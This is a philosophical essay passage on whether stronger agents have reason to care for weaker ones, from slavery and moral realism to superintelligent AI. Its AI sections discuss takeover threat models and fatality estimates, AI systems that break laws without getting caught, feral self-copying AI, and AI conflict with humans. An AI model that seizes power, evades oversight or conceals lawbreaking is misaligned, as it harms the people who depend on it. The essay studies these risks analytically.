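Suppose that if the weak had no moral claims, 90% of the people who profit from exploiting them would deny that they had any, and that if the weak did have claims, 80% would still deny it. If we start at 50%, one such person's denial lowers the probability that the weak have claims only to about 47%, but one such person's admission raises it to 67%. The Sheffield cutlers gave evidence of this kind when they petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose business. A rich person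 who gives up nothing by caring about the weak provides much weaker evidence, but has less to gain from believing in their claims than a slave owner had from denying them.

Debunking arguments don't leave the strong free to do as they like. If neither side's beliefs are justified, we don't know whether the weak have moral claims, and someone who doesn't know whether an act would seriously wrong another being has a reason to be careful.

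In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how we can recognise an improvement in moral norms without assuming that our own norms are best. She proposes judging the process that led to the change. If people changed their norms because they learned something, we have reason to think the new norms are better. They can learn by reducing bias or by trying out new social arrangements, which she calls "experiments in living".

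In her work on slavery, Anderson argues that power biases people, because those who can ignore other people's complaints easily mistake what suits them for what is right. Moral principles did little to correct this bias. Slave owners accepted the Golden Rule but denied that it condemned slavery, since an owner could say that he would want a master too if he were as incapable as he believed his slaves to be. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her example of John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about his work. He came to regard it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

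Anderson thinks that the powerful changed their minds largely because the enslaved and their allies challenged them. Revolts and the testimony of former slaves made it harder to believe that slaves were content or incapable of freedom. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) adds that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone they affect helps to design and interpret them. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried forms of free labour after slavery, and the freed people disputed the terms. Planters could point to falling sugar production as proof that emancipation had failed, but the people who had left the plantations might have disagreed.

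If Anderson is right, concern for the enslaved spread partly because powerful people had to face evidence they had been able to ignore. That cause is connected with the truth, so the second premise of the debunking argument is false for at least part of the history.

It can be hard to tell whether the powerful have learned something or have just lost. Cofnas thinks the norms a society adopts depend largely on the balance of power between factions. French troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe by winning a war, and nobody would call that correcting an error. The powerful are more likely to have learned something if they still accept the new norm after the pressure has gone, as most Britons did once the colonies were quiet.

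Another difficulty is that many of the weak, including pigs, infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities, can't challenge the strong by testifying, petitioning or disputing how others interpret an experiment. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that she studies, from a broadly contractualist point of view, what people owe to each other. If the strong give up their biases only when the people they dominate challenge them, correcting moral error also depends on power, and those with the least power are the least likely to benefit. Advocates can speak for them, but if Anderson is right about slavery, sympathetic advocates are not enough.

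### Keeping the commitment without realism

Street answers the dilemma by rejecting realism. On the constructivist view she sketches, something is a reason for a person if they would still judge it to be one after testing all their value judgements against one another. Breaking a bone is bad, on this view, because we evolved to think so and still think so on reflection. There is no independent truth that evolution could have missed, so learning that our values have accidental causes is no reason to give them up.

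People can still make moral mistakes on this view. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgement conflicts with the rest of what they value and wouldn't survive reflection. But a person whose values are consistently cruel makes no mistake. In later work Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly consistent. She accepts that he has reason to torture them, although the rest of us have reason to stop him. The Athenian envoys at Melos may have been in a similar position. Kahane adds that universal benevolence is very hard to defend on a view like Street's, because it starts from attitudes that include strong partiality.

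If concern depends on safety, Street's view has another awkward consequence. Suppose a famine makes the people of a rich country stop caring about its disabled citizens, and none of their other values gives them a reason to continue. On Street's account, they no longer have a reason to care. We could try to avoid this by defining "wrong" as whatever our present attitudes condemn, so that neglect would still be "wrong" in a famine. Street points out that the starving could define the word by their own attitudes, and then they and we would be talking about different things.

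The philosopher Simon Blackburn has a better way of dealing with the famine. He thinks that moral statements express attitudes, but that people who accept this can still talk much as realists do, a position he calls quasi-realism. For example, he holds that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, not just because people disapprove of it. We can therefore say now that abandoning disabled people would be wrong even if a famine stopped everyone from caring about them. This expresses our present disapproval of what we might become. However, Kahane notes that Street later counted some forms of quasi-realism as realist in her sense. If Blackburn says that the starving would be mistaken, he still has to explain why their attitudes should be less reliable than ours.

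The American philosopher Richard Rorty was more willing to do without such an explanation. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argued that people can think a belief worth dying for while knowing that only historical accidents caused it. He thought that cruelty was the worst thing people do, and that nobody could prove this, without arguing in a circle, to someone who didn't already care about it. In a 1993 lecture on human rights, he also accepted something very like the security hypothesis. He thought that frightened people have little attention to spare for strangers, while people who feel safe can listen to sad stories about their lives and come to sympathise with them. He concluded that we should make more people safe and tell them more of these stories.

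Commitments of this kind may not survive hardship as well as Rorty hoped. Parents who learn that evolution explains their love go on loving their children, but they see their children every day. Most people never see the prisoners and farm animals they are supposed to care about, so they may find it easier to stop caring once they think of their concern as an accident.

Anti-realists also lose a reason to expect other rational agents to agree with them. If universal benevolence is a truth that reason can discover, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe, we should expect rational beings to converge on it wherever they start from, much as they would on arithmetic. On Street's view, agreement depends on starting with similar attitudes. Charles Darwin suggested that if people lived like hive bees, mothers would think it right to kill their fertile daughters, and on Street's view they could think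 so without making any error in reasoning.

Realists can't assume that this agreement would lead to action. Singer and de Lazari-Radek, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguish the reasons people have from the reasons that move them. The second kind requires a desire, so a perfectly rational agent might agree that the weak matter and still have no wish to help them.

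## Whether agents stronger than humans would care about humans

Researchers who study the dangers of AI have argued for years over whether a superintelligence would want to help people at all. Such a system might have nothing to fear or gain from humans, and in that case the security and rough-equality hypotheses differ most. There is no superintelligence to observe, so both sides reason from human evolution, how companies train AI systems, and how people treat animals.

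### Why kindness might be an accident

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known pessimists. In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that niceness is unnatural. He was answering people who hope that an AI will learn to care about others if it develops among them and gets rewards for treating them well. These optimists point out that psychopaths are still a minority of humans, apparently because people can often tell who really cares about them and prefer to deal with those who do.

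Soares replies that an agent can get the benefits of kindness without being kind. Our kinder ancestors probably left more children because they formed alliances more easily. But an agent can also win allies by building a long record of honesty, by letting others inspect its reasoning, or by merging with them completely. The last two might be quite easy for software, though they are nearly impossible for a person.

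He also thinks another mind's kindness could differ from human kindness in many details. Two agents that both care about their partners may still differ in how much weight they give to a partner's aims, how patient they are and what they count as cheating. People have learned to expect that power corrupts, but an AI might turn on its partners under some other condition that nobody knows to watch for.

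Kindness may also depend on how the human brain works. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template. Imagining another person's pain then made them feel some of it themselves, which would explain why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike body or brain to use as a template, so it must learn from scratch how people work. It could then predict pain very accurately without wincing.

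Other researchers disagree about whether empathy arises by default. In Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that brains learn to predict how good or bad a situation will be and apply the prediction to similar situations, including someone else's injury, so empathy didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that being injured isn't very similar to seeing someone else injured, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that are alike, such as tofu and feta. Even if Millidge is right, an AI could come to empathize with human pain this way only if it had something similar to pain itself.

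Finally, Soares doubts that an AI would stay kind once it began to examine its own values. He imagines one that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices this inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might get rid of the kindness. Buchanan and Powell's dog lover resolves a similar inconsistency by giving up pork after learning about pigs, but he could also have resolved it by ceasing to care about dogs. An agent that values kindness has a reason to avoid changes that would remove it, much as most parents would refuse a pill that ended their love for their children. This protects kindness only if it is already fairly strong when the agent starts examining its values.

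Yudkowsky and Soares think culture made human kindness even more accidental. Christians who believed God had made all people equal played a large part in ending slavery, and If Anyone Builds It expresses doubt that humanity was bound to reach the same view. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. The Dissenters' role in British abolition supports their view. The Jains are evidence against it, because they extended concern to all living things without Christianity. But Jains have human brains, so their example shows only that more than one human culture can develop such concern.

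### Counting the accidents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, thinks this list of accidents is much weaker evidence than it seems. He uses "kindness" to mean giving at least a little weight to what existing weak agents want. He understands Yudkowsky to believe that an alien species would have about a 5% chance of being kind, and an AI a chance close to zero.

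The disagreement depends on how the accidents of our ancestors' lives combined to produce kindness. Suppose there were ten such accidents, and another kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of sharing each one. If kindness requires all ten, only one such mind in 1,024 will be kind. If any one is enough to produce a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 will be at least a little kind. Christiano thinks the accidents on Yudkowsky's list contribute separately, so a longer list makes some kindness more likely.

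This is a good reply for aliens but a weaker one for AI systems, because the features aren't independent. A machine with no relatives probably also has no childhood and no tribe, so it could easily lack most of them at once. Christiano answers that other influences encourage AI systems to be kind, since companies train them to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind, and reward them for behaving kindly toward humans.

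Soares could say that people picked kindness as the trait to look for because they have it themselves, since any species may think its own quirks are universal. Christiano doesn't think this objection applies. It would if we expected aliens to enjoy ice cream because we do. But any species that builds a powerful AI has a reason to ask whether the AI will spare it, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves. Humans are then our one example of an intelligent species, and they are slightly kind.

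Christiano accepts that the arguments against AI kindness could lower the chance that an AI is a little kind to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero. He also concedes that companies keep training AI systems after they become intelligent, whereas natural selection shaped humans mostly before they could reason well. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it. Soares was unsure whether he was more than 90% confident that people would end up dead. By the end of the exchange, he thought there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep people alive but alter them to suit itself.

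### A billionth of the universe

Even a very small amount of kindness might be enough for a superintelligence to spare humanity, because doing so would take only a small share of the resources it could have. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on many things that matter little to most people, such as preserving wildlife and honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

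Yudkowsky answers that an agent has to want to give up even a small share. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would be like the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to do it. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the size of the universe will protect us from an AI that doesn't care about us at all, but it doesn't address Christiano's argument, which is about an AI that cares slightly.

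An AI that cares slightly about humans may give them a little or nothing, depending on the shape of its preferences. Suppose it spends a share *h* of its resources on humans and the remaining share *x* on everything else, and gives humans a weight *w*. If it maximises *w* log *h* + (1 − *w*) log *x*, each doubling of spending on humans is worth the same to it, and it chooses *h* = *w*. An AI that gives humans a billionth of the weight then gives them a billionth of its resources. But if it maximises *wh* + (1 − *w*)*x*, it gives them nothing unless *w* is more than a half.

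A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) objects that an AI that cares slightly about humans might give them nothing rather than a small share of its resources. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would eat only peaches, rather than making apples 1% of their diet. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The last point is probably true of people, but it applies to an AI only if its preferences are structured roughly like ours.

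Greenblatt's notes contain the most detailed estimates of what would happen to people if AI systems whose aims conflict with their developers' intentions had already seized power.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including attempts to keep power | 5% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% |

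These add up to about 25%. Greenblatt thinks that around 35% of people would die in the cases where humanity survives, so about half of all people die on average. He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight wish to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance that they have such a wish and it is enough. He says these numbers are guesses. A slight wish could prevent deaths that are a side effect of growth, but it would do little for people whose deaths made the takeover more likely to succeed.

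Christiano also estimates about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks the most likely reason is conflict between AI systems rather than their indifference to humans. Slowing down for a month to keep the Earth habitable would hardly reduce the total resources they could eventually have, but it might cause one of them to lose a war.

### Giving the weak what they want

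An AI could care about humans and still treat them terribly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, lists ways of caring that most people would hate. An AI might grant every wish anyone makes, including a wish for the world to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI has to care in just the right way, and that such a small target is hard to hit.

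Christiano thinks an AI's concern for humans could take a wider range of forms and still protect them. Someone who tries to help people and finds that they hate it will usually try something else. An AI that paid any attention to what people told it would quickly learn that they didn't want to die. This seems right about the worst outcomes, but it is less reassuring about Soares's main worry, which is slow changes that people accept one at a time and would have rejected if they had seen where they led.

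In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what makes humans nicer than Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He thinks nice agents give weight to what others want because others want it, and respect boundaries, such as other people's bodies and property. He doesn't attribute the difference to humans having better plans for the universe. A utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible would also have a reason to replace our bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

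Carlsmith imagines a group of people whose passion is making paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and a liberal society would leave them alone. They work so hard and so well that they become richer and more powerful than everyone else combined. They still respect other people's rights, and everybody has plenty of space, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, though it would be a very different kind of loss from being murdered.

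Carlsmith's distinction matters because a stronger agent might respect our boundaries without feeling any affection for us. Hume thought that we could take land from creatures too weak to resist as long as we treated them gently. Benevolent machines that reasoned this way could gently move humanity to a smaller planet. Machines that respected boundaries would leave us where we are, even if they found us uninteresting. But Carlsmith admits that in the world Yudkowsky describes, only hard power and ethics can make a boundary hold. If the machines have all the power, our boundaries depend entirely on their ethics. He doesn't claim that they will share this part of human ethics, and he says that liberal norms have mostly been useful to agents of roughly comparable power.

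Carlsmith applies the same standard to humans. Yudkowsky proposed that if programmers could build an AI to carry out anyone's considered wishes, they should have it follow those of all humanity rather than only their own, partly for the sake of fairness. Carlsmith asks why fairness should stop at humans. If we already shared the world with peaceful AI systems that had moral standing, the argument for leaving them out just because they wanted different things would also justify leaving out many people.

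### What people do with animals

Both sides use animals as evidence, since animals are the clearest case of beings that humans dominate. Christiano says that people care a little about what cows want, and that humanity spends much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting weaker creatures. The claim about spending is easily true, since a millionth of the world's output is about $100 million a year and one British charity, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, spends more than that.

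Soares prefers the example of horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had replaced them. People keep most of the horses there now because they enjoy riding them or having them around. Horses survived after they stopped being useful, as Christiano would expect, but in far smaller numbers and on terms that suit their owners. Soares adds that even people who love nature would probably change it if they could, for instance by removing the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI might be fond of humans in the same way and still change them.

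A superintelligence might treat humans more like wild animals than farmed ones, though factory farming is the most frightening comparison. People keep chickens in terrible conditions because they want eggs and meat, but a superintelligence that could build better workers than us would have no similar reason to farm people. People seldom set out to exterminate a wild species, but they clear its forest for farmland, and later some of them spend money on saving the last few hundred animals. Laws such as the US Endangered Species Act protect the species, but they don't help the animals that starved when the forest was cleared.

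Most people's kindness to animals is thus real, but it involves little sacrifice, and other interests easily outweigh it. This supports Christiano's view that a dominant species can have a trace of concern for weaker ones, but also the pessimists' view that no one should rely on that concern much.

### Competition between AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that individual developers' intentions may not matter much. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works.

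Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can and sometimes more, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. Hendrycks calls the winners of this process selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whatever they intend. Because software can change within minutes, a human lifetime could contain millions of generations of AIs.

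He then argues that much of what made humans cooperative would not protect us. Reciprocity would work only while we had something to offer, and people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another. We are much more closely related to cows than to any machine, and he notes that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Groups of AI systems alone would do better than groups that included humans. He sees more promise in good incentives, in giving AI systems something like a conscience, and in coalitions of cooperative agents that restrain selfish ones, as in Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchies. He thinks all of these safeguards have flaws, however.

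Hendrycks also discusses the hope that more intelligent beings will be more moral. This hope rests on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems will act on them. Someone who was 70% sure of each, given the ones before, would be only 34% sure of all three. The second assumption is easy to overlook, but it could be false. A utilitarian AI might decide that humans use too much energy for the happiness they produce, and AI systems that drew up a fair social contract might exclude humans, as humans usually exclude cows from theirs.

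Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, but think it resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders chose the animals that obeyed and didn't bite. People who buy AI systems also want obedience, and developers can plan ahead, which natural selection can't. Even ruthless competition between firms could therefore favour docile machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

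Their comparison weakens Hendrycks's conclusion, but docility isn't the same as concern for the weak. Breeders also produced guard dogs, which are gentle with their owners and attack other people on command. A firm that wants an obedient AI may be content if the AI cheats the firm's customers. How the AI treats customers then depends on the people who give the orders.

Selection is also slow to remove a trait that requires very little sacrifice. Consider two groups of AI systems, one growing by 2% a year and the other identical except that it sets aside a billionth of its yearly growth for humans. The kinder group would take about 35 billion years to fall to half the size of its rival. Competition threatens such a small amount of kindness only when a brief delay could decide which group wins.

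### Institutions that stop needing people

Humans could lose their protection without any AI turning against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, who also lose the means to make them do so.

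This is the rough-equality hypothesis applied to institutions, and the history of the vote gives it some support. Workers who produce most of a country's output can bring down a government by going on strike, but if their share fell to 2%, the government might not notice. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to states funded by oil, which can pay their police and army without taxing citizens and so have less need to listen to citizens. Losses of economic and political power would reinforce each other, since people with less economic power would also find it harder to defend their political rights.

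The evidence from oil is less clear than the comparison suggests. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which fits the idea that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But even Norway needs its citizens to work, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs them to.

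Many institutions look after people they don't need, such as those with profound intellectual disabilities, because relatives and other voters, whom the state does need, insist on it. If machines made everyone unnecessary, those relatives and voters would lose the leverage they use to protect the weak, and everyone's treatment would depend on what the machines' owners and managers cared about.

### Trading with stronger machines

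Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making AI systems and humans useful to each other. They think that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 units if neither attacks, 5 if it alone attacks and disables the other, 1 if both attack, and 0 if only the other attacks. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

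Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period. If trade raises the value of peace enough, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the better choice for a side that expects an attack, so the trades also have to build trust. Salib and Goldstein argue that protection from needless cruelty, which the law gives to some animals, would do little for human safety because it gives an AI nothing to lose by going to war.

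Salib and Goldstein's plan is mutual advantage in Gauthier's sense, and it has the same weak point. If the AI becomes strong enough to get 9 units from a successful attack, peace, which gives it 7, is no longer its better option. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that this shows only that trade can be better than leaving the other party alone, not that it is better than taking what the other party has. If a person's work is worth 5 units a day to an AI, and the land that feeds the person is worth 50, the AI gains much more by taking the land than by trading. He points out that European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often took their land instead.

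Property law might still restrain an AI that owned a lot and feared losing it. But strong parties can respect one another's property while ignoring everyone else's, as those settlers did. The proposal looks most useful while AI systems are powerful enough to do great damage but still need what humans can offer. Carlsmith thinks such a period is quite likely, and habits of fair dealing formed then might last. They would last only if AI systems valued fair dealing for its own sake, which returns us to the question of whether those systems would care about humans.

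### How language models judge the weak

Experimenters can at least ask existing models about beings with less power. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about a thousand statements that treated animals worse because of their species. The models reliably recognised such statements but rarely condemned them. When asked to write persuasive text, they often justified harm to farm animals while refusing to justify harm to other animals. They seem to have absorbed the views of the people whose writing they learned from, including the exceptions people make for animals they eat.

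In choices between one human and several animals, the models saved the human more often than people did. But they showed no preference for humans when both had equal mental capacities, and they tended to save the animal when it was more capable. Most of the people in Caviola and colleagues' earlier research still chose the human. This difference may mean that the models favor humans for their mental capacities, though Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest this only tentatively. If so, a model's concern for humans could rest on the belief that humans are the most capable beings around, and more capable machines would undermine it.

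Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, looked for something closer to the favouritism Hendrycks predicts. They asked models to choose between products, research papers and films using short descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models chose the model-described items more often than human judges did. The models may be responding to a familiar style, which isn't the same as favouring the author. This bias could still put people at a disadvantage if firms used models to choose suppliers or job applicants.

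Neither study shows how a model would treat people it could safely ignore. The models gave opinions and recommendations, and had nothing to gain by treating anyone badly.

### Whether stronger beings would be right to put themselves first

Stronger agents might also be justified in sacrificing us. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that technology could produce "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. We already recognise differences in status between a rock, a mouse and a human, and he sees no good reason to think the series ends with us. A mouse can't understand what gives humans their status, so our failure to imagine a higher status is weak evidence that there isn't one.

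Many people accept painful and fatal experiments on mice to develop medicines for humans. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be permitted to sacrifice humans for some great benefit to themselves. Agar concludes that we shouldn't create them. This seems sensible, since we wrong nobody by not creating them, and creating them would pose a serious risk to people who already exist.

Allen Buchanan had argued earlier that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act and be accountable for their actions has full moral status, and reasoning better doesn't raise that status. On this view, a superintelligence would have no more right to kill a human than a more intelligent person has to kill a less intelligent one. But the threshold falls just below our own abilities, which looks suspiciously convenient. It also doesn't protect mice, or humans who can't reason in this way.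 Its defenders have to explain why greater mental capacity matters so much below the threshold and not at all above it.

Stronger beings might outweigh us even if each of them counted only as much as a human. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes what he calls fission–fusion monsters, which can split into many individuals and merge again. Such a being could divide into a million just before an election or a distribution of food, claim a million votes or shares, and merge again afterwards. He also considers utility monsters, Robert Nozick's name for beings that get far more happiness from any resource than we do. An impartial utilitarian would give them nearly everything. A theory that treats every individual equally could therefore leave very little for humans.

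In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would be better off without humans. He rejected the idea that humans should accept such a verdict. He thought a person who was persuaded by the aliens' arguments and helped them would have missed the real question, "Which side are you on?" He argued that there is no point of view of the universe from which humans, or anyone else, are important. In his view, we care about human beings because we are human, and this is not a prejudice like racism that we ought to outgrow.

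Williams gives humans a good reason to resist without giving the aliens a reason to stop. If humans can be loyal to their own kind without further justification, so can the aliens. Many of the participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies seem to have accepted this, since they thought that other species should put their own members first. A human who wants to say that the aliens would be wronging us, and not just opposing us, needs something like subject-centred justice, but it would then be hard to explain why humans do not wrong pigs in the same way.

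### When humans are the stronger party

For now, humans have power over the AI systems they build. In October 2026, Business Standard reported, the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on November 12. The ban covers extreme cases and leaves users free to vent ordinary frustration, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the ban is a precaution, and it restricts users very little. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, believes that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer. According to TechSpot, he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. If he is right about control, the danger would exist even if the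 models could suffer, so it wouldn't show that we owed them nothing. His objection is also to what developers teach their models, and a company can stop its users from tormenting a model without training the model to resist being switched off.
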